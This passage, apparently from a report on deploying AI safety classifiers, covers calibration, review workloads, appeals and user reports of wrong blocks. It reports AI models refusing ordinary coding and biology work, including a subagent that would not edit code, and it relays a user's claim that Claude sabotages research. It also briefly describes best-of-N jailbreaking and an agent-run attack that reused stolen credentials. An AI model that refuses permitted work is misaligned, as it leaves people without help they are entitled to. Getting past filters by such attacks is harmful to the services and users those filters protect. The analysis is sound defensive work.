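The usual fix is temperature scaling. Before converting a raw score into a probability, the developer divides it by a number called the temperature, chosen to make the probabilities fit a labelled set. With the standard conversion, a conversation with a raw score of −4 has a 1.8% probability of harm. A temperature of 2 changes the score to −2 and the probability to 11.9%, so a developer that flags at 5% would let the conversation through before scaling and stop it afterwards. Dividing every score by the same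 number doesn't change their ranking, so a developer that sets its threshold by a false-positive budget would stop the same conversations with or without scaling.

Temperature scaling doesn't correct for a test set with a larger share of harmful cases than live traffic. If half the test set is harmful, an accurate score of 90% means the odds that a conversation is harmful are 9 to 1. If 1 live conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. A developer that applied the cost rule to the uncorrected 90% would flag far too many harmless conversations.

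Probabilities this small are also hard to check. With a cost ratio of 1,400, the threshold is about 0.07%, and among 10,000 conversations whose true probability of harm is 0.07%, only about seven are harmful.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee about false positives, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. It works like this:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its scores no longer change.
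2. Collect harmless examples that played no part in training it, and score them.
3. For each new conversation, count how many of these examples score at least as high.
4. Add one to the count, and divide by the number of examples plus one.
5. Flag the conversation if the result is no higher than the target false-positive rate.

With 1,999 harmless examples and a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, the filter flags a conversation if at most nine examples score at least as high, because (9 + 1) ÷ 2,000 is 0.5%. If a new harmless conversation comes from the same population as the examples, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 2,000, so it has a 0.5% chance of ranking in the top ten and being wrongly flagged. Tied scores can only lower that chance.

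In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on e-mail, with phishing and spam as the harmful class. They used 2,000 legitimate e-mails for calibration and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. For comparison, they set ordinary thresholds using a separate validation set.

| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
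|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT, trained for the task** | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, instructed** | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| **GPT-4o, instructed** | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the target, but GPT-4o's recall fell sharply. GPT-4o gave only 10 distinct scores across all the e-mails, and Claude only 11, so their thresholds could move only in large steps. To get the false-positive rate below 1%, GPT-4o's threshold had to move past a group of e-mails with the same score. Averaging three varied GPT-4o runs produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Temperature scaling did not change any of the results for ordinary thresholds.

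The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the conformal method. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate e-mails, so chance alone is unlikely to turn a 1% false-positive rate there into 4% on the test set. Part of the difference for Claude probably comes from how the ordinary method handled tied scores.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration examples with new harmless cases would not change the probabilities. A change in traffic breaks this assumption. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate e-mails from the company Enron and tested it on those from the SpamAssassin collection, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, twice the target.

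A change in traffic can push the false-positive rate above its target by the largest multiple when the target is very low. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic, and then 5% of harmless traffic comes from a new kind of user. If the filter flagged everything these users wrote, the overall rate would be about 5.1%.

A developer can watch for such changes by comparing recent scores with those from the calibration period. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and raises an alarm when their distribution moves too far from a fixed reference. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, and detection took an average of about 40 prompts with the 100-score window. But the reference prompts were harmless and most of the prompts after the change were harmful,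 a much larger change than a new group of harmless users would cause.

The monitor also has its own threshold, and on mixed traffic like a live service's, its false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong reset it. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so the developer has to read conversations to learn whether errors have increased. Automatic repair is also unreliable. Leong tried giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, but for three of four classifiers all the weights fell to the same minimum value, so the adjustment did nothing.

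### How many harmless cases a developer needs

If a filter flags none of 3,000 harmless cases, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. This works only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at these cases. A developer that tries many thresholds and keeps one with no false flags may have picked one that did well by chance.

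Chen and colleagues include a bound that covers every possible threshold at once. With *m* independent harmless cases and an accepted failure probability δ, the true false-positive rate exceeds the planned one by at most:

margin = √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × m))

For a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 95% confidence, *m* is ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million. It is this large because the bound holds for any distribution of scores and also covers thresholds that flag about half the traffic, where chance variation is greatest. A developer checking only one strict threshold needs a much smaller *m*.

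| What the developer wants | Independent harmless cases |
|---|---|
| **A conformal threshold with an average false-positive rate of at most 0.1%** | At least 999 |
| **95% confidence that one fixed threshold has a rate below 0.1%** | About 3,000, with no false positives |
| **A rate near 0.5%, measured to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence** | About 19,000 |
| **95% confidence that no threshold exceeds its planned rate by more than 0.1 points** | About 1.8 million |

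The conformal figure is low because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 999 examples, the filter flags only conversations that score above every one of them. In about 1 in 20 such sets, the highest score would be low enough for the true false-positive rate to exceed 0.3%. Bista and colleagues saw the same kind of variation at their 1% target. With 100 calibration e-mails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 e-mails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and they recommend using at least that many.

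All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose 3,000 conversations come from 30 users with 100 each, and conversations by the same user have a modest correlation of 0.1 in whether the filter flags them. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they provide as much information as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 275, independent conversations. Finding no false positives would then rule out only rates above about 1.1%.

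For agents, the developer should measure the share of sessions that are falsely flagged. Keeping that share to 0.1% for 100-check sessions would require an error rate of about 0.001% per check if errors were independent, and confirming that rate would take about 300,000 harmless checks without an error. Testing 3,000 whole sessions from different users measures this share directly, without assuming anything about how checks within a session are related.

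### From fresh traffic to a staged release

Before launch, the developer should test the threshold on recent conversations that it used neither to train the classifier nor to choose the threshold. They should come from many users and cover at least a full week, since weekday and weekend traffic differ. The developer should keep conversations that an older filter flagged, because deleting them also removes the harmless conversations most likely to be wrongly flagged and makes the measured false-positive rate too low. People should then read a sample of the conversations that the new filter flags to estimate how many are harmless. When harm is rare, the developer can calculate the rate by assuming that almost all the unflagged conversations are harmless.

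A shadow run extends this test to live traffic while the old filter still protects the service. In the running example, the developer expects about 5,100 flags a day. If the shadow run produces 19,000, the threshold doesn't hold, and the developer can find out why before the new filter blocks any answers.

A shadow run doesn't measure how users react to the filter, because they don't know about the flags. After launch, someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question three times and set off three more flags. The run also provides little evidence about recall, because harmful conversations are rare and nobody has labelled those that the filter missed. The developer therefore has to test known attacks separately at the same threshold.

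The developer should then break down the results by language and profession. Suppose 1% of the running example's traffic is security work, and the filter wrongly flags 20% of it. Security work then accounts for 2,000 of the 5,000 daily false flags, while the false-flag rate for all other traffic is about 0.3%. Language is easy to detect, but a developer usually has to infer profession from the subject of the conversation or ask business customers to take part. Small groups also take longer to test. A language with 0.1% of the traffic supplies about 1,000 conversations a day, so collecting 3,000 takes three days, or longer if a few users write most of them.

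If these results are acceptable, the developer can turn the filter on for perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. At 1%, the running example has 10,000 conversations and about 50 false flags a day. If the false-flag rate tripled, there would be about 150 a day, and the developer would notice within a day. A problem in a language with 1% of the traffic could stay hidden longer, because at this stage that language would normally produce only one false flag every two days.

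The developer should decide in advance what would make it turn the filter off again, such as a flag rate twice that of the shadow run. It should also select users, not individual conversations, for each stage. Otherwise a user may get an answer in the morning and a refusal to the same question in the afternoon, and the developer can't see how often the filter interrupts one person's work.

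## Human review of flagged sessions

Once a filter is running, people read flagged conversations to decide what happens to each user and to estimate how often the filter is wrong. Reviewers should start with the most alarming flags when looking for attackers, but pick flags at random when measuring errors.

### From a flag to a decision

In a typical review, software first merges repeated flags from the same conversation, attaches the rule the filter applied, and summarizes long sessions. A general reviewer then reads the flagged part and enough of the rest to understand it. If the case depends on virology or exploit code, the reviewer passes it to a specialist. Someone then decides whether to lift the block, keep it or act against the account, and the user can appeal.

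Anthropic and OpenAI have each published parts of their process for reviewing flagged sessions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff with limited access to user information look at the flagged interaction, the conversation around it and patterns of behaviour over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which covers business customers of its most capable models, says that by default no employee can read these customers' stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

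Sometimes a developer acts before anyone has reviewed the flag. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company whose software connects directly to OpenAI's models may temporarily lose access while OpenAI reviews suspicious activity. If the company uses the customer identifiers OpenAI had planned, OpenAI may cut off only the suspected user, after human review and warnings. To regain access before a seven-day period ends, a company has to contact support. When access is suspended during review, a longer review makes a false positive more harmful.

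The reviewer needs to see the rule, the flagged passage and the messages around it. Names, employers and payment details rarely help, so the software can hide them. It should also hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, because people who see a score of 0.97 will tend to confirm the flag. It is harder to decide when to show the account's history, since ten earlier flags may come from a persistent attacker or from a penetration tester's routine work. A reasonable compromise is to have the reviewer judge the session first and see the history only when deciding about the account.

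An automated summary can also mislead a reviewer. A model summarizing a flagged session may focus on the alarming parts and leave out an early message in which the user pasted the client's written permission. Reviewers should be able to open the full text of the session.

Four verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Ransomware for use against a named company | Keep the block and consider acting against the account |
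| **Filter error** | A student's question about storing vaccines | Lift the block and add similar examples to the training data |
| **Disputed rule** | A novelist teaching the model an invented language | Send the case to the people who write the rules |
| **Cannot tell** | An exploit for a client's server, with no sign of the client's permission | Ask the user for evidence, or offer verification |

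Without a "cannot tell" option, reviewers would have to guess, and the developer would count their guesses as findings. If reviewers often choose that option for one kind of work, reading those sessions more carefully probably won't help, and the developer needs to know who the user is.

### Fifty-three reviewers

The filter in the running example produces about 5,100 flags a day. At five minutes each, reading them all takes 425 hours, which would occupy 53 reviewers working eight hours without a break. Flags arrive every day, but each reviewer works five days a week, so the developer needs about 74 reviewers. If reviewers pass one flag in 20 to a specialist who spends 20 minutes on it, the developer also needs 11 specialists on duty each day. Only 95 of the day's flags are correct, so the general reviewers spend about four and a half hours for every harmful conversation in the queue.

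A large AI company could do this much review for one filter, but it may run many. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company can run multiple classifiers at once, each designed to detect a different harm. An agent session with a hundred steps would also probably take longer than five minutes to review. Developers therefore have to reduce how much reviewers read, and some ways of doing so make the verdicts useless for measuring errors.

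| Remedy | Daily reading time | Harmful conversations that reviewers see, of 95 | Effect on measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read 500 flags at random** | 42 hours | About 9 | Only chance variation |
| **Read the 500 most severe** | 42 hours | Perhaps 60 | Usually makes it too high |
| **Group flags by account** | Depends on how flags cluster | Up to 95 | Changes what the developer is counting |
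| **Let a model sort first** | 49 hours | 90 | Makes it too high unless people also check what the model closed |

The figure of 60 for severity ranking is an assumption. If it held, 12% of the flags reviewers read would be correct, more than six times the whole filter's true precision of 1.9%. A developer that mistook 12% for the filter's precision would badly underestimate how much harmless work it was stopping.

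Grouping flags by account saves time because a reviewer who has understood one project can often judge its other flags quickly. But suppose one penetration tester has 40 false flags, and ten attackers have one correct flag each. The filter is right for 20% of flags but for 10 of the 11 accounts, or 91%. A developer that switches from counting flags to counting accounts may think its filter has improved. And if the reviewer reads one of the tester's flags and applies the verdict to all 40, one wrong verdict adds 40 errors to the data.

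The table assumes that the sorting model closes 90% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones before human review. That leaves about 590 flags, 15% of them correct, which six people can read in a day. The model also closes about five harmful cases along with about 4,500 harmless ones. Someone who checked 450 randomly chosen closed flags a day would find one of these harmful cases about every two days, so the developer would learn only slowly that the model was too lenient.

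It makes sense to set aside a random sample of flags for measurement before any sorting, then use the other methods to find attackers in the rest. Reading 200 random flags a day takes about 17 hours of work, roughly a day's work for two reviewers, and yields 6,000 verdicts a month. Reviewers should not know which cases belong to the sample, because they may read those cases more carefully.

### Misuse across sessions and accounts

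Some attacks are hard to recognize from a single session, even for a careful reviewer. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. If each has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A reviewer who opens one of the failures sees a single blocked question. If the attacker spreads the attempts over 50 accounts, each account has only six, and the pattern appears only when someone compares accounts.

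Other misuse may contain no alarming request, because a thief using a company's stolen login can send requests that each look ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case, which comes from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), is good evidence that attackers work across sessions. The report's cases involve the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they are not evidence that attackers had done this with Fable 5.

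A developer has to store traffic to find such patterns. Many business customers had bought zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days, after which the company deletes the data unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the data. The rule has applied to Fable 5.2 since November. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

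The case for storing data is strong, but the case for keeping it for 30 days is less clear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a meaningful period but doesn't show that detection requires 30 days. An attacker could wait more than a month between steps, but keeping data longer would expose more confidential material if someone broke into the storage.

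Anthropic expected customers to object. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's warning that the policy would "be unpopular" and endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Banks, law firms and other regulated customers objected partly to the storage of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another supplier hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. These customers also objected over who would read the data, since many of them work under rules that restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

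### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across the stored requests. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans.
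3. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of the text.
4. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, gives a limit of seven calendar days on Anthropic's own platform.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing the documentation, reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored safety records, which are in a protected format. To read the transcripts, the security team presumably has to find the conversations in the company's own logs. A customer without good logs could therefore receive an alert and have little to review.

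According to Abdullahi, the beta also excludes uploaded files, the results of requests processed in batches, session data from Anthropic's managed agents, and workspaces set up for American health-privacy rules. While they waited for the new system, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still checked their traffic, but Anthropic had no stored conversations to monitor across sessions.

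Anthropic receives an alert and data about each case, but its staff cannot read the conversation. They can still count cases by type of harm and see how customers resolve them. If the share of cases closed as false alarms jumps after an update to the monitoring, the update probably caused it. Anthropic can also compare customers. If nine banks dismiss 95% of their cases and a tenth dismisses 60%, either the tenth bank has a problem or its reviewers use a different standard.

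The customer's verdict will sometimes be better than Anthropic's would have been. A bank knows whether it authorized a penetration test, so it can resolve many cases that an outside reviewer would have to mark "cannot tell". But the bank probably has no virologist, and it has reasons to close an embarrassing case quietly. Anthropic can't check the verdict against the text, and if customers report only "false alarm", it can't tell whether the filter made an error or the customer disagrees with the rule.

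The loss is greatest when Anthropic tries to correct the errors. Knowing that a filter often misjudges insurance documents is less useful than having the documents, and the company has promised not to use this data to train models or classifiers. It could invent similar examples or ask customers to volunteer redacted ones. It could also study false positives among customers whose conversations its reviewers may read, but their work may differ from a bank's in the ways that cause the errors.

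OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, a month before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Metz adds that OpenAI is testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its technology processes them. Developers may therefore come to rely more on their customers to learn about false positives.

### How reviewers go wrong

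A reviewer in the running example who reads 96 flags a day will find fewer than two correct ones. After several weeks, she may easily start to skim the flags and dismiss them all. Her record would still look excellent, because she would be right 98% of the time by marking every flag as a mistake.

Even careful reviewers can confirm many false flags when nearly every flag is false. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones. Each day they would confirm about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones. If every confirmed flag led to a ban, more than half of the bans would be unjustified.

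If a second reviewer with the same error rates reads the 186 confirmed flags, and the two reviewers make mistakes independently, about 77 correct flags and 2 false ones remain. The extra reading takes 15.5 hours a day, or the work of about two more reviewers. The second review removes 98 false flags and loses nine correct ones, which is clearly worthwhile before a ban.

As in labelling, the second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. If only confirmed flags get a second reading, the second reviewer can guess the verdict even when it is hidden. Adding an equal number of dismissed flags prevents this and doubles the extra work. But it reveals little about harmful conversations that the first reviewers overlooked. Under the same assumptions, reading 186 dismissed flags a day would uncover one such conversation about every three days.

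The developer can measure these misses much faster by planting cases whose correct verdict it already knows. If one flag in 20 is a planted harmful conversation, a reviewer judges about 50 of them in ten working days. If she catches 45, her estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. Planting also raises the harmful share of the queue from about 2% to 7%, which may help reviewers stay alert. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. The developer also has to remove them before calculating the filter's precision.

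Reviewers may also defer to the classifier, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. A developer can measure it by having two groups review the same flags and showing the classifier's label to only one group. If the group that sees the label confirms 8% of the flags and the other confirms 3%, the label is influencing the verdicts. Two reviewers who both see the label may agree without either having judged the case properly.

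Double review also fails when both reviewers lack the same knowledge. Two people without training in virology may both mistake routine vaccine work for something sinister because it involves growing a pathogen, or miss a dangerous request written in dull technical language. Specialists catch the first error if general reviewers refer doubtful cases to them, but they never see a dangerous request that general reviewers confidently dismissed. The developer should therefore send a random sample of flags from each subject straight to specialists and compare their verdicts with those of the general reviewers.

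### Appeals and reversed bans

An appeal gives the developer evidence that the first reviewer may not have had. When OpenAI closes an account, it emails the user a link to appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that the company may reassess a decision if it receives further information, and will reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds.

Users cannot always tell whether a person has read their appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in résumés from applicants for jobs that involve simulated attacks. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a standard message. If the account is accurate, a person reading the conversation could probably have seen the mistake within a minute.

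Anthropic publishes totals of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, July edition).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
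|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July–December 2024** | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| **January–June 2025** | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| **July–December 2025** | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| **January–June 2026** | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people less accurately or handled appeals more thoroughly or generously, but the totals don't show which. They also don't separate bans that began with a safety filter from the rest. Anthropic (2025), the edition covering early 2025, describes bans for breaking the company's usage policy, while later editions also mention its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The later totals may therefore include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, which don't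 indicate how well a biology filter works.

The reversal rate also doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. If every reversal was justified and every ban without a successful appeal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. The lower figure may be closer, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But it may still be too low, because some innocent users probably open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing, and a hurried reviewer can wrongly reject an appeal.

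Appeals on online platforms in general succeed more often than appeals against Anthropic's bans. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. These include decisions about single posts, which differ from account bans, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate.

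The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually produce more comparable figures, because it requires regular reports on complaints, automated tools and the people who moderate content. Anthropic's report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the act. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with stricter duties.

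## Feedback and verified access for professional users

Most people whose work a filter wrongly blocks keep their accounts, so they have no ban to appeal. They get no answer, or one from a weaker model, and the developer learns of the mistake only if they report it. Reports from professionals are especially useful because they can contain facts that a reviewer won't find in the flagged text, such as whether a client agreed to a test. The developer can use these reports to correct the filter for everyone. It can also verify who the professionals are and give them looser settings.

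### Ways to report a wrong block

The quickest way for users to report a suspected filter error is a command in the tool itself. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can type "/feedback" when they think the filter has wrongly sent their request to a weaker model. A report command can attach the conversation and the software version automatically, so the developer doesn't have to ask for them. According to OpenAI, customers who connect their own software can see in their request logs which model answered.

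Block notices sometimes steer people away from reporting errors. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reproduces the message that users of the standard GPT-5.5 model may see after a cyber flag. The message suggests that anyone who thinks the flag is wrong rephrase the request, and it points security professionals to the company's verification program, but it doesn't mention reporting the error. An engineer whose rephrased request works has little reason to report the original block, and attackers get the same advice to rephrase.

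A support request is appropriate for a customer who has lost all access, which can happen when OpenAI suspends a company's connection during a review. But support staff also handle billing and passwords, and may not recognize a filter error.

Public issue trackers and forums let users confirm one another's reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a tracker on GitHub where anyone can read the complaints. Few professionals can post a client's code or an unpublished protein sequence there, so public reports probably come mostly from people whose work isn't confidential. Some users complain on social media instead. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that the engineer Pietro Schirano wrote on X in November 2026 that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research, and that an Anthropic spokesman replied the next day.

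Developers also ask selected customers for feedback directly. OpenAI works with security companies such as Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, and says it wants to learn from them where evaluation, verification or safeguards need to be tighter. The partners presumably also report where safeguards are too tight. Anthropic gets similar information from the application form for the highest level of its cyber program, which requires organizations to describe the work they can't do at the level below. This gives Anthropic a list of blocked tasks written by specialists.

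### One report, from arrival to regression test

In April 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor that can run Claude, posted *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) on Cursor's forum. The user had asked for trivial changes, such as switching a value from true to false or writing "Hello, world!", and received a message saying that Anthropic's usage policy blocked the request. The post listed the steps that produced the error, described the expected behavior, and included a request ID.

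A developer that received this report could handle it as follows:

1. Find the stored request by its ID and read everything the classifier received. A code editor usually sends open files, earlier messages and its own instructions along with the line the user typed.
2. Check which model and which filter were running. The user had entered the model as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", which names two different models.
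3. Have a reviewer decide whether the block was a filter error, a correct application of a disputed rule, or neither.
4. If it was a filter error, remove parts of the request one at a time until the score falls below the threshold. The cause might turn out to be an open test file that repeatedly mentions "payloads" and "killing" a process, both ordinary terms in programming.
5. Write new harmless examples that use these terms in other projects, and harmful examples that use them too, so the classifier doesn't learn that "payload" is always innocent.
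6. Retrain the classifier on the new examples, then run it on the original request, which stayed out of the training data.
7. Run the known attacks again to make sure that recall hasn't fallen.

The original request then becomes a regression test, a check that every later version of the filter has to pass. Keeping it out of the training data matters because a classifier may memorize the request and still block similar ones. A developer with 500 such tests can't use them to estimate the filter's false-positive rate, because it chose only requests that an earlier version had wrongly blocked.

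The Cursor user also noticed that the error became more frequent when they repeated the same prompt. A fixed classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so something else was probably changing. The conversation may have grown longer with each attempt, or the filter may have become stricter for this account. Anthropic may make its detection more sensitive for users who seem to break its rules repeatedly. If that happened here, the early false positives would have helped cause the later ones, and new training examples would fix only part of the problem.

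### The Opus 4.7 complaints

The Cursor report was one of many. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* says that users filed over 30 reports on Claude Code's GitHub tracker in April 2026 about policy blocks on seemingly harmless content, and attributes the blocks to an updated classifier released with Opus 4.7. The blocked work included routine software development and computational structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other molecules.

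Suppose users had earlier filed three such reports a month. A rise from 3 to 30 is far too large to be chance, but the false-positive rate need not have risen tenfold. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = harmless conversations × false-positive rate × share of false flags that users report

If traffic doubled, the false-positive rate doubled, and users became two and a half times as likely to report an error, reports would also rise tenfold. SC Media says complaints began growing in October 2025, months before Opus 4.7, so the new classifier can't explain all of the growth. Publicity may also have added to the count. One Reddit thread about refusals got more than 2,300 upvotes, and people who read that others have the same problem are more likely to report their own.

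Many users were already unhappy with Claude for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes several weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse, including a widely shared GitHub post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic found three separate causes. One was a March 4 change that lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which Anthropic made because long waits had made the program look frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after users said they would rather wait, and had fixed all three problems by April 20. None of these problems involved a safety filter, but someone annoyed by five weeks of poor answers may report a refusal they would otherwise have ignored.

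Anthropic's investigation is a good example of how a developer should treat complaints. The company looked for the separate faults behind what users experienced as one decline and corrected each of them.

Some of the refusals may not have come from the classifier either. In *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, the pseudonymous blogger rentierdigital counts hundreds of refusal reports on GitHub in April and blames three sentences that Claude Code adds whenever the model reads a file. In these cases a subagent, a copy of the model that handles part of a task, read some files and then explained that a system instruction forbade it to change the code. One user's blog post is weak evidence about the cause, but the symptom does differ from the Cursor user's. The subagent wrote an answer explaining why it couldn't continue, whereas the Cursor user's message said the usage policy had blocked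 the request, which points to a filter. The two counts, "over 30" and "hundreds", therefore probably cover different problems. If the blogger is right, retraining the classifier would not have helped these users.

Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, from the same weeks, also mentions bugs in the release and strange refusals, some of them still unsolved. Together, the reports are good evidence that harmless work was being refused in several fields, but they give little indication of how often. The filter in the running example would make about 150,000 false flags a month, so if users sent 30 reports in a month, they would be reporting one false flag in 5,000.

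### Who reports and who stays silent

A developer that used complaints to judge where its filter makes errors would get a distorted picture. In the running example, suppose again that 2,000 of the day's 5,000 false flags fall on security work. If security professionals report one false flag in 100 and everyone else reports one in 10,000, the developer receives about 20 reports a day from security professionals and one every three days from everyone else. Security work would make up 98% of the reports but only 40% of the errors.

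Users' temperament matters as well as their profession. Mowshowitz writes that Opus 4.7 responds badly to users who treat it badly, and hints that these users most enjoy posting on the internet.

Other users work around the filter. Schirano built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passes research work from Claude to competing models. He also complained in public, but a user who switched models without complaining would not appear in the figures. If enough frustrated users did this, complaints would fall even though the filter had not changed.

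Users can't report problems with a safeguard they can't see, such as the hidden one on Fable 5 that Willison criticized. Even users who notice a bad result may not know what caused it. Replying to Schirano, the Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus said the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. These included its work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. A complaint about badly written kernels would therefore be justified, but changing a filter couldn't fix the problem.

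Misusers whose requests are correctly flagged may also complain. In the running example, 95 of the 5,095 daily flags are correct. If misusers were as likely to complain as everyone else who is flagged, they would make about 2% of complaints. If they were ten times as likely, because they need the answer more or want to learn how the filter works, they would make about 16%. Someone attacking a company can describe the work as an authorized test as easily as a professional can. A developer that added every reported request to its harmless training examples would therefore let attackers help train the filter.

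Even selected partners report their results unevenly. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave certain organizations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in their own systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from only 33 reports, and fewer than half of the organizations shared how many flaws they had fixed. If partners often don't report their fixes when asked, they will probably not report every wrongly blocked request either.

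Reports are much better for finding kinds of error than for measuring how often each occurs. If one kind makes up 1% of independent reports, 300 reports give the developer a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer can then look for that kind in a random sample of flags to find out how common it is.

### Separate thresholds for verified users

Some false positives will remain however many reports a developer receives, because a classifier whose only input is text can't distinguish an authorized penetration test from an attack. With verified access, the developer checks a user's identity and work, then applies a looser filter to that user.

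The cost formula explains why this can be reasonable. The evidence needed to justify a flag depends partly on how common harm is in the group. If the two kinds of error keep the same relative cost but only 1 conversation in 1,000,000 is harmful, instead of 1 in 10,000, the filter needs about 100 times as much evidence before it should act. With a miss 1,400 times as costly as a false alarm, as in the running example, the bell-curve version gives these results:

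| Group | Harmful conversations | Required likelihood ratio | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All users** | 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 95% | 0.5% |
| **Verified users** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 710 | 71% | 0.012% |

The looser threshold cuts false flags by a factor of about 40, but it misses 29% of harmful conversations instead of 5%. That miss rate is acceptable under the formula because there are so few harmful conversations to miss. The benefit is smaller for people whose work looks like an attack. If the general threshold flags 20% of harmless penetration tests, the looser one would still flag about 2.7%, assuming the tests' scores have the same spread as those of other harmless traffic.

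Besides moving a threshold, an access program can change the rules so that a penetration test counts as permitted work for a verified team, or give the team a model trained to refuse less.

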